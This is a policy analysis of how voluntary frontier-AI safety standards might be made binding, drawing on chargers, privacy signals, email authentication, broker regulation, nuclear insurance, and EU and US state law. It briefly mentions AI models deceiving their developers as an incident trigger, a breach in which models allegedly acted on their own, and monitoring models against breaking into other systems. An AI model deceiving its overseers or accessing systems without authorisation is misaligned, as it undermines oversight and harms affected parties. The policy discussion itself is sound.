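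The loss of government oversight also makes the plan riskier under competition law. In 1975 the US Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange fix its members' commissions because a federal agency supervised the rates. Without an agency supervising it, the Authority couldn't rely on similar protection if it coordinated a slowdown. It could publish tests and certify auditors with much less risk if it didn't use them to keep competitors out.

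### Reach over Chinese open-weight developers

Hassabis wants the body to be led by the United States but have international influence. It would have no authority over Chinese companies such as Moonshot, which released its Kimi K3 model in the same month as the proposal. Fortune reported that President Xi Jinping had signalled continued support for open-source AI, so Beijing seems unlikely to make its developers seek permission from an American industry body.

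The Authority could still test their open-weight models without the developers' consent and use the results to warn businesses considering them. But the test would come too late, after the weights were public. The 30-day review before release would therefore be most valuable for the developers least likely to take part.

Suppose 100 people want an AI model's help with a cyberattack, and the Authority's standards lead its members to stop 80 of them. If 60 of those 80 can get equally good help from a Chinese open-weight model, the standards prevent only 20 attacks. They would prevent more of the attacks that only the newest closed models could assist with, at least until open models caught up. Defenders could use that time to repair the systems most at risk.

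The Authority's best chance of influencing Chinese developers is probably through their foreign customers. If insurers or large companies required its certificate, Moonshot might decide the business was worth an early test. American cloud companies could also refuse to host models that failed, though a joint refusal would raise antitrust questions. Neither measure would stop someone from running a downloaded model on their own computers.

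## Before-and-after cases of bringing holdouts in

Nobody has seriously tried using insurers or large customers to make frontier developers follow a standard, but other industries have more experience with such pressure. In five cases, a government, a pair of dominant companies or a group of insurers pressured firms that had ignored or sidestepped a standard, or might have done so. The pressure worked in most cases, though often less deeply than the headline figures suggest.

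### Europe's common phone charger

In 2009, phones sold in Europe used more than 30 kinds of charger. That March, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, told manufacturers to agree on a common one or face legislation. In June, fourteen of them signed an agreement based on the micro-USB connector, according to EUbusiness' *A common European mobile phone charger* (2011). Apple signed but did not have to change its phones, because the agreement also counted a phone as compliant if its maker offered an adapter.

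The European Commission's *Briefing Note* (2019), which officials wrote for a meeting with Apple in November 2012, says the adapter clause was included "in order to accommodate Apple". The adapter cost about €20. Apple had just replaced its old connector with another proprietary one, Lightning, so owners of older iPhones also needed new accessories. The officials hoped Apple would drop the adapter or at least put a free one in every box, but they could only ask, because Apple was already complying with the agreement as written.

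The signatories reported that 95% of their new models in the first half of 2012 could use the common charger. By 2021 the number of charger types had fallen from 30 to 3, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021). The voluntary agreement achieved a lot, but about 20% of smartphones still had a proprietary connector. The first agreement expired in 2014, and the one that industry proposed in 2018 still let companies use their own connectors at the phone end of the cable. Members of the European Parliament complained about "vetoes of strong market players". The Commission expected proprietary connectors to keep a share of about 22% in 2030 if nobody passed a law.

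The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2380* (2022) specifies a technical standard for the USB-C port and requires the port to be on the device itself, "accessible and operational at all times", so supplying an adapter is not enough to comply. The rule has applied to phones and eleven other kinds of device since December 28, 2024, and to laptops since April 2026.

A month before the EU adopted the directive, Apple's head of marketing, Greg Joswiak, said "we'll have to comply; we have no choice" (TechSpot). Apple released the first iPhone with USB-C in September 2023, fifteen months before the deadline. At the launch, it gave a different reason, that USB-C had become "a universally accepted standard" (DW's *Apple unveils iPhone with USB-C charger in line with EU law*, 2023).

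That reason has some basis. Apple had already moved its Macs and many iPads to USB-C (TechCentral, 2022), so the iPhone might have followed anyway. Other manufacturers were also adopting the port voluntarily. In a 2023 sample of products that the directive didn't cover, 11 of 17 drones and 8 of 20 virtual-reality headsets had it, but only 4 of 63 smartwatches and other wearables did, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

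Apple's handling of its older phones is better evidence that the law mattered. In December 2024 it stopped selling the iPhone 14 and two other Lightning models in every EU country, but kept selling them in the United States, India and China. It also withdrew them from Northern Ireland, which follows the EU's rules for goods, but not from the rest of the United Kingdom. TechRepublic thought Apple would probably have discontinued the iPhone 14 in September 2025 anyway, so the law's measurable effect on these phones was to end their EU sales about nine months early. Nobody knows how long Apple would have waited to drop Lightning from the whole iPhone line without the law.

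Joswiak mainly objected that a law can freeze a technology. He argued that if Europe had forced everyone to use micro-USB, nobody would have invented Lightning or USB-C. "Nobody" is too strong, but a binding law in 2009 would have required a connector that the industry has since largely abandoned. The directive lets the Commission update the required standard, which reduces this problem. The problem would be much bigger for AI tests, because they go out of date faster than connectors.

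### From Do Not Track to Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent websites a request not to track the user. Privacy researchers proposed it in 2009, and all the major browsers offered it by the end of 2012. Websites mostly ignored it, since no law or contract required them to comply.

The W3C set up a group in 2011 to decide what a site should do when it received a browser's Do Not Track signal. Advertisers and privacy advocates could not agree on what counted as tracking. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer would send the signal by default, and advertisers objected that a default was not a user's choice. A large advertising trade group left the talks the next year. The W3C closed the group in January 2019, citing a lack of adoption.

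Meanwhile, a 2013 California law required websites only to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track. Many sites complied by stating in their privacy policies that they did not respond to it, without changing their conduct.

Global Privacy Control, which a group of browser makers, publishers and privacy organisations launched in 2020, works in almost the same way. With each request, the browser sends a signal that the user doesn't want the site to sell or share their personal information. The main difference is that California's privacy law gives residents the right to opt out of such sales, and the state's regulations treat the signal as a valid way to do so.

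In August 2022 the California Attorney General announced a settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora. Sephora had let other companies track visitors to its website in exchange for services such as targeted advertising. The attorney general alleged that this was a sale of personal information, and that Sephora hadn't told customers about it and had ignored opt-out signals. Sephora had also failed to fix the problems within the 30 days that the law then allowed. According to Courthouse News, the company replied that California's definition of a "sale" covered the common practice of using cookies.

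Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. It also had to honour the signal, correct its privacy policy, revise its contracts and report its progress to the attorney general, according to Crowell's *$1.2 Million CCPA Settlement with Sephora Focuses on Sale of Personal Information*. The same day, the attorney general sent notices to other businesses that appeared to be ignoring the signal.

The payment was tiny for a company with billions of dollars in annual sales. Suppose honouring the signal costs a retailer $500,000 a year in lost advertising income, and the state catches one offender in ten. A $1.2 million penalty then averages $120,000 per offender, so a retailer that cares only about money would keep ignoring the signal. Until January 1, 2023, the automatic 30-day grace period weakened the incentive further, because a company could wait for a notice, fix its website and pay nothing.

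Those figures are invented, and the chance of detection may be much higher than one in ten. Anyone can send the signal and check whether the advertising trackers still load, so a regulator can test thousands of sites automatically.

Comparing the two signals is a fairly good test of what legal force adds, because they are so alike technically. The test is imperfect because "do not sell my information" is a narrower and clearer request than "do not track me". One settlement also can't show how many websites now obey. The law's reach was uncertain at first, too. Inside Privacy pointed out that the attorney general's announcement did not address open questions about the signal's status under amendments that were about to take effect. New regulations largely settled the matter in 2023.

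Most people still don't send the signal. Chrome, Safari and Edge had no built-in setting for sending it when California passed a further law in October 2025, so their users had to find and install an extension. That law requires browsers to include a setting from January 1, 2027. It shifts the pressure from websites to a few browser makers, some of which also earn money from advertising. Its effect won't be visible until well into 2027.

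### Google, Yahoo and unauthenticated email

Email was not designed to prove who sent a message, so a criminal can easily put a bank's address in the "from" line. Engineers developed three standards to deal with this. With SPF, a company publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its email. With DKIM, the company's server adds a digital signature to each message. DMARC, which a group including Google and Yahoo released in 2012, checks that at least one of these matches the address the reader sees. It also lets the company tell other email services whether to take no action on messages that fail, send them to spam, or reject them.

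More than a decade later, many companies that sent large amounts of email still hadn't set these up. Senders bore the cost, while much of the benefit went to people who would otherwise have received fraudulent messages. In this respect, email authentication is closer to a safety standard than USB-C is.

On October 3, 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would have to adopt all three. Google defines a bulk sender as roughly anyone who sends 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, according to Mailgun, an email company. The requirements took effect in February 2024, and in April Google began gradually rejecting messages that didn't comply. A business that refused would lose touch with its customers on Gmail.

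According to Google figures cited in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, with 265 billion fewer sent in 2024. If both numbers use the same baseline, the total fell from about 408 billion to 143 billion. Valimail counted 2.5 million web domains that newly adopted authentication or published a DMARC record in the first 60 days of the year. Valimail sells email authentication, so it has an interest in the policy looking successful, but the timing fits the new rule well.

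The total also includes more than adoption by holdouts. Some legitimate businesses began to authenticate their email, but some spammers probably just gave up on messages that Gmail would reject. Spammers can also authenticate email from domains they own, so authentication doesn't prove that a sender is honest.

Adoption was shallower than it appears from the totals. AutoSPF's *Google & Yahoo's Bulk Sender Mandate* cites 2025 data in which 63% of senders with a DMARC record used the weakest setting, under which they receive reports of forged messages but don't ask other email services to stop them.

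Google's rule required no more than that, since its guidance, as quoted in a Sophos forum, lists a minimum policy of "none". The weak setting can be a sensible first step, because a company that asks receivers to reject failing mail before it has found all its own mail servers may block its own invoices. But many companies seem to have stopped there. Apple's adapter was a similar response to the European agreement and met its wording at the lowest cost.

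In Mailgun's survey, 36.9% of senders didn't know about the new requirements, although many of them sent too little email to be affected.

Google and Yahoo already wanted the standard, as Apple did when it limited the lifetime of website certificates, and they could test every message as it arrived.

### How American brokers lost the choice to stay out

Demis Hassabis modelled his proposal for AI on FINRA, which grew out of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). A 1938 law, the Maloney Act, allowed associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. The NASD registered the following year. Membership was voluntary, but the law let the association give brokers a strong reason to join.

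Dealers commonly sold shares to one another at a discount and to the public at full price. The NASD could forbid its members to give non-member dealers better terms than they gave the public. If a mutual fund's shares sold for $100 to the public and $94 to members, a member made $6 on each share it resold, while a non-member had to pay $100 and made nothing.

The rule had much less effect on firms that didn't buy from other dealers. A company that sold its own mutual fund through its own sales force, for example, didn't need the discount. These firms stayed outside, and for years the SEC had only limited power over their staff's training and everyday conduct.

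In 1964 Congress gave the SEC authority to write such rules for non-members, and the agency began to supervise them directly. A firm could still refuse to join the NASD, but it would then face similar rules from the SEC. This meant the government had to run and staff a second system for the firms that stayed out, and the SEC eventually asked Congress to let it stop running that system.

In 1983, Congress made it unlawful for a broker to trade most securities without belonging to a registered association, unless it traded only on an exchange of which it was a member (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 98-38*, 1983). The law took effect six months later. A broker's federal registration now isn't effective until the broker has joined (U.S. Code, 2017).

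Universal membership took 45 years, even though a statute backed the association from the beginning. Bringing in the last non-members may not have changed what brokers did, because those firms had already been under direct federal rules for almost two decades. It mainly moved their supervision from the government to the industry.

The 1983 law also lets the SEC grant exemptions, and one that suited small firms when it was written later let large ones avoid joining FINRA. It covered exchange members that did little business elsewhere but put no limit on certain trading for a firm's own account, so electronic trading firms could do a large business away from their exchanges without becoming FINRA members. The SEC proposed narrowing the exemption in 2022 (RegAlert, *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members*, 2022) and adopted a version of the change in 2023.

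The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would copy FINRA's structure without the law that makes brokers join. Even in 1939, FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, had Congress's permission to put outsiders at a disadvantage. The Authority's founders would risk an antitrust suit if they did the same.

It's also hard to see what the founders could withhold from outsiders. The most useful things the Authority could offer are probably safety tests and warnings about attacks. Brokers who were denied a discount lost money, but withholding a warning from a developer might leave its users exposed, so the punishment would partly fall on the people the Authority was supposed to protect. Meta and NVIDIA also don't depend on the founders the way a small broker depended on other dealers.

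The Authority could still write rules, train auditors and show that its methods work. Congress could later make membership compulsory, as it did for brokers, or have an agency apply similar rules to outsiders. The second option, the 1964 approach, might be more acceptable to companies like Cohere, which object to taking orders from their competitors. It would cost the government more, since the agency would need its own experts to supervise the outsiders.

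### Nuclear operators as one another's insurers

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Carter (Claims Journal, 2010). INPO sends experienced staff into plants to look for weaknesses and shares lessons among operators. No law requires companies to join, but according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member.

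Fear is part of the explanation, since the utilities believed that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. But chemical companies were afraid too after Bhopal, and their Responsible Care programme achieved little. The nuclear utilities also faced pressure from their insurers and their regulator.

According to American Nuclear Insurers, federal law requires large commercial reactors to carry financial protection against claims from the public. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also required on-site property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site, so that owners could pay for clean-up. In 1980 the industry set up a mutual insurer, which now covers every US nuclear plant (Wikipedia's *Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited*). A mutual belongs to its policyholders, so a large claim by one plant costs the others money. If 20 equal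 owners shared a $1 billion loss, each would bear $50 million.

A utility therefore has a direct financial interest in how carefully its competitors run their reactors. Devanney, a blogger who much prefers INPO to the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Camacho reports only that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The NRC requires operators to carry insurance, so INPO membership is less voluntary than it looks.

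The NRC also relies on INPO to oversee much of the industry's training, and it can shut down a plant. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. After the shutdown, INPO sent the company a scathing letter, and the top executives left in 1988. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the NRC had closed the plant.

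American reactors have become more reliable, producing about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Camacho cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Safer operation often paid for itself by avoiding shutdowns. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

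INPO doesn't account for all of the improvement. The NRC tightened its own requirements after the accident, operators gained experience, and in the late 1990s many plants got new owners or began selling power at market prices, which rewarded them for running more. Because every utility joined INPO, researchers also can't compare members with non-members, which they could do for Responsible Care.

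The safety record is even harder to interpret. Camacho writes that the country has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, but serious accidents are so rare that a long period without one could be partly luck. According to 2009 testimony to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, no member of the public had suffered a radiation injury from a US commercial plant in over 50 years. That period includes the Three Mile Island accident and two decades before INPO existed, so the claim is very weak evidence about INPO's effect.

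INPO now has holdouts. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, told Camacho it was "too early" to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Several of these start-ups have never run a plant, so they have not yet faced the pressure that operators do. Some may join when they need insurance. The NRC's chair has justified plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture, which INPO helped to build among companies that had all joined.

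After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the co-chairman of the presidential commission investigating it said the group might recommend that offshore drilling adopt a version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body. He said this would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

### Speed, strength and what each lever needs

| Lever | Speed | Effect on holdouts | Role of the state |
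|---|---|---|---|
| Law naming a technical standard (USB-C) | 13 years of mostly voluntary efforts, then 10 months from the law to the first USB-C iPhone | Apple changed the iPhone worldwide | Passes the law and polices the market |
| Law backing a signal (Global Privacy Control) | Just under 2 years from launch to the Sephora settlement | Sephora agreed to comply; the effect on other sites is less clear | Creates the right and brings cases |
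| Gatekeeper (email) | 6 months from announcement to first rejections | 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, but often weak settings | None |
| Member discounts, then compulsory membership (brokers) | 45 years | Nearly all joined, with some exemptions | A statute from the start, then two more |
| Insurance and shared risk (nuclear power) | Less than a year to found INPO | Every utility joined; reliability rose for several possible reasons | Requires insurance, licenses plants and can close them |

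The gatekeeper worked fastest and was the only one that needed no help from the state. The charger law had the clearest effect on a powerful company that didn't want to change. Insurance probably influenced daily operations the most, but it followed a frightening accident and depended on rules requiring operators to buy it. When one AI developer causes harm, its competitors' reputations suffer somewhat too, but developers have no comparable obligation to cover one another's losses.

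The first three levers depended on a rule that an outsider could check easily. Anyone can see whether a phone has a USB-C port, and a computer can check in a fraction of a second whether an email carries a valid signature. Google could not have tested whether a company had a careless attitude to security, so it could not have rejected messages on that basis. If compliance with a rule can't be measured, a gatekeeper has nothing to test, and a government's lawyers may spend years arguing about what the rule means.

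Compulsory membership can begin without such a rule for conduct, because the state only has to check whether a firm has joined. The association can then write detailed rules and send examiners. Insurance can also start with expert judgement. INPO's teams can assess a control room without a single yes-or-no test, but they need access to the plant, and the operator must have something to lose if the teams find the plant badly run.

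Some requirements for frontier AI are already easy to check, such as whether a developer published a test report before releasing a model or filed an incident report on time. A cloud provider could make the test report a condition of hosting almost immediately. But Apple's adapter and the weak email settings suggest that some developers would publish the shortest report that passed. Finding out whether the tests were any good would require inspectors with access inside the company.

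## Laws, purchasing rules and liability that reach frontier developers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, test the model and order changes. No American agency has such broad powers, but state laws, contracts and lawsuits can sometimes make a voluntary standard binding on a developer. The effect depends largely on whether the developer must follow a particular standard or can write its own.

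### The EU code of practice and its non-signatories

The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act describes each duty in a few lines, so a company can't easily tell how much testing is enough.

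The code of practice sets out the detail in separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only the most advanced models. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that thirteen independent experts drafted the code. Companies could comment on the drafts.

Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show it complies with the AI Act by following the code, which involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than other methods. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,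 Microsoft and Amazon.

A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance "through other means", in the words of the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the code, so the code serves as a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. For example, the code generally expects both outside experts and the developer's own staff to evaluate an advanced model. A non-signatory that used only its own staff would have to explain why this was good enough.

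Meta rejected the code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The company is still not listed as a signatory. Its absence doesn't show whether it complies with the Act or follows the code in practice, so its case is not yet evidence that Meta has adopted the code or that the code is irrelevant.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It announced this on July 31, 2025, two days before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and called the copyright rules an overreach. The European Commission says that xAI must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in another way.

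xAI's choice is some evidence that legal backing helps. The company never signed the White House commitments of 2023, which had no law behind them, but it did sign a safety text when the alternative was to justify its own methods to a regulator. Still, xAI had also said that it supported AI safety, and a signature doesn't tell us what changed inside the company.

### What the EU has done since August

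The European Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, and refusing a request for information is enough to incur a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be €3 billion. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that the Commission's AI Office can also require a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

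The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have already signed the code or to be complying with all three of its chapters another way. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as September 1 and says that more than 30 companies received requests.

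The Office may struggle to use its powers fully. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the end of July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October that a draft procedure would let six kinds of investigative step restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. This would give the Office ample time to act, but ten years is a long time in AI, and a fine imposed after eight years would do little for anyone harmed in the first year.

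The EU has also amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, which delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. But the high-risk rules were postponed shortly before they were due to start, so it isn't unreasonable for a company to wait for a deadline to move.

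None of this binds a developer to a consortium's standard. The Open Secure AI Alliance could get its incident-reporting scheme, SAFE, into European practice only through the code or through a formal European standard. The code's signatories run a task force, chaired by the AI Office, on how to apply it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not in the alliance, but they have all signed the code and so have a place on the task force.

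### California and New York on "industry-consensus" practices

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to mentioning consortia. It requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025).

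The clause requires a company to describe its approach, but not to adopt any particular standard. OpenAI could probably satisfy it by writing that it had reviewed SAFE and preferred its own procedure. That statement would have to be true, because the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about a company's framework.

The law has more force once a developer makes a promise, because a company must follow its own published framework and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Anthropic's framework promised to report incidents to SAFE within four business days, missing that deadline could break California law. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. A company can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

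SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An equally capable model trained with less computing could fall outside the law. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amendment brought it close to California's law, though some of its wording is stricter. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" incorporating standards and consensus practices. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for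 violations after the first.

New York also gives a new state office the power to write rules. California's legislators considered letting their attorney general update the law's definitions but dropped the idea, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. New York's office might be able to use its power to specify what a good description of consensus practices looks like. It is doubtful that the office could also require a named standard, because the extra powers in the law mainly concern reporting and publication.

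The office will at least have staff and money. Large developers must register with it and share its costs, and the state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois has gone further on inspection. Its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, follows the California and New York model (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*) but also requires annual independent audits of frontier developers (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Auditors need something to measure a company against, so the requirement could create demand for a detailed standard. But if they check only whether a company follows its own framework, a developer with modest promises will pass easily.

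### Different deadlines for the same incident

The state laws, the EU code and SAFE all include incident reports, but they cover different events.

| Scheme | First report due | Main triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 4 business days | Unauthorised access by an AI system, breaches of confidential data and some near misses | Voluntary draft |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | In force |
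| New York | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same as California | From January 2027 |
| EU code | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Deaths, serious harm, major disruption and serious security breaches | In use by signatories |

The July breach at Hugging Face would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident in California. It injured nobody, and the damage would have had to exceed $1 billion to count as catastrophic. OpenAI might have had to report the breach if its models had deceived the company in a way that showed a greatly increased risk. SAFE would have covered the breach whether or not those conditions were met, so it could fill a gap in the law.

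Companies that file with SAFE would still have to report to California and New York. Both states can accept a substitute for their own incident rules, but only a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict. A federal agency could publish guidance based on SAFE's reporting rules, and the two states could recognise it if it covered the same incidents and met their deadlines. Developers would then have a practical reason to use SAFE's format, and Congress wouldn't have to pass a law.

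### Whose agreement counts as consensus

Neither state defines industry consensus, so a court or regulator would have to decide whether a group without OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can produce it.

The alliance has a decent argument that if a group's process was open and balanced, a powerful company shouldn't be able to veto the result by not taking part. The US government's usual definition of consensus doesn't require unanimity, and if absence counted as a veto, the companies that most need a rule could always block it.

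The wording of the laws suggests otherwise. Both legislatures found that "the major artificial intelligence developers" had already made publishing safety frameworks "an industry best practice". This is their only example of an industry practice, and the strongest companies established it themselves. A judge might doubt that there is an industry consensus on testing frontier models if none of the leading developers agrees with it.

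| Possible source of consensus | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Secure AI Alliance | About 120 members, including many companies that use AI | No finished standard, and four of the largest developers are missing |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large developers, with practical experience of the risks | No seats for customers, smaller developers or the public |
| Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Would include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Hasn't launched, and its competitors call it a cartel |
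| EU code of practice | Independent authors, and signatures from most of the largest developers | Written to meet a European law, without Meta's signature |

The Forum's guidance is probably the best authority on subjects that only developers can test, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The alliance is a better authority on incidents at businesses that use AI agents, because its members include such businesses. But a developer can cite whichever body suits it, as Lerner and Tirole's model of friendly certifiers would predict. The two states could limit this by asking each company to say which standards it rejected and why.

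### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. President Trump published it that day under the title "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

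Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of checks that each company promised. First, the company monitors its models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and tries to stop them from breaking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator examines the same safeguards. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and follows up on them.

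This system of compliance would be ordinary in a brokerage firm but is more unusual for AI, and it involves companies that have refused to join one another's groups. Meta, which has not signed the EU code or joined the alliance, agreed to outside audits alongside its main competitors. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so the Commitment could become another standards body.

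But the Commitment has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). The administration was considering whether to turn it into law or regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

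The first clear test is the December 31 deadline for hiring auditors. A company could meet it with a narrow contract, so the auditor's instructions will matter more than whether the company hired one on time. It would help to know whether the auditor can choose what to examine, speak to staff privately and publish its findings.

A broken promise could still lead to a legal case. The Federal Trade Commission, which pursued Microsoft over its claims about Passport, can act against companies that mislead consumers, but Trump left the commission out when he listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. California may be the more likely enforcer. A developer that includes the promised audit in its published framework has to carry it out, and may have to pay a penalty if it falsely claims that an audit took place.

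On December 4, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA had signed ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI after a meeting with King Charles III. The principles are general and resemble a code of ethics more than a technical standard.

### Bills before Congress

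A federal statute could end much of this uncertainty. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 a day for each violation, according to Mills. A year-long violation could cost $91 million. An earlier bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced models before release.

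Both bills would put a government body between the industry's standards and the companies. This seems wiser than writing one consortium's text into a statute, because an agency could adopt a good test from the alliance or the Frontier Model Forum and later replace it. The agency would need its own technical staff, or it might approve whatever the largest companies gave it.

Neither bill seems likely to pass soon. Duball reported that Trump opposed federal AI legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered an earlier set of congressional proposals obsolete. Both bills will lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

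A federal law could also weaken current protections. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and some members of Congress have already tried to block state AI rules. A national standard that replaced the state laws would remove the duty to follow a published framework, unless Congress included a similar duty.

### What The T.J. Hooper means for an absent developer

A court can hold a company responsible without any AI statute. In March 1928, two tugs, including the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, so the owner could say it had followed industry custom.

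The federal appeals court in New York rejected this defence in 1932. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful precaution. Custom is evidence of reasonable care, but in his words, "courts must in the end say what is required".

Under the ruling, leading developers can't limit their legal duties by agreeing among themselves that few precautions are necessary. The ruling doesn't make a consortium's standard binding either. An injured person would have to persuade the court that a reasonable developer would have taken the missing precaution and that it would have prevented the harm.

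Hand later expressed the idea as a formula in a 1947 case about another barge. A company is careless if it fails to take a precaution when *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. For a precaution that reduces a risk without removing it, *P* is the amount by which the probability falls. If keeping detailed logs of an AI agent's actions costs a developer $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million loss from 1% to 0.4%, the yearly benefit is 0.006 × $500 million, or $3 million. That is more than the logs cost, so leaving them out would be careless.

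A consortium can affect such a case even if the defendant never joined. If a hundred companies keep these logs, a developer will find it hard to argue that keeping them is impractical or too expensive. Published incident reports would also give the court better estimates of *P* and *L*. So a standard may still matter even if the strongest firms ignore it, though this may only become clear after an accident.

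A class action against OpenAI in San Francisco alleges that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer-crime law, and argues that the company can't escape responsibility by saying its models acted on their own, according to Duball. California has generally barred that defence since January 2026. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share-offering prospectus. A company that expects such claims has a reason to adopt a respectable standard before an accident.

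Lawsuits are a poor way to prevent the worst outcomes, though. They take years, and courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. A company also can't pay more than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would be weakest for the accidents that people fear most. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $2 trillion of harm, at least three-quarters of the loss would fall on others.

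### Purchasing terms

Buyers can impose safety standards by contract, without waiting for an accident or a statute. A bank could require an AI developer to report relevant incidents to SAFE within four business days. If the developer signed and then failed to report, the bank could end the contract or sue. The developer would have to follow a standard it hadn't helped write, at least for that customer.

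The alliance is well placed to try this because many of its members buy frontier models. A developer would probably refuse a single small customer, but would find it harder to refuse Microsoft or Amazon. Each member could start with its next contract renewal, and would learn a lot from the developer's reply.

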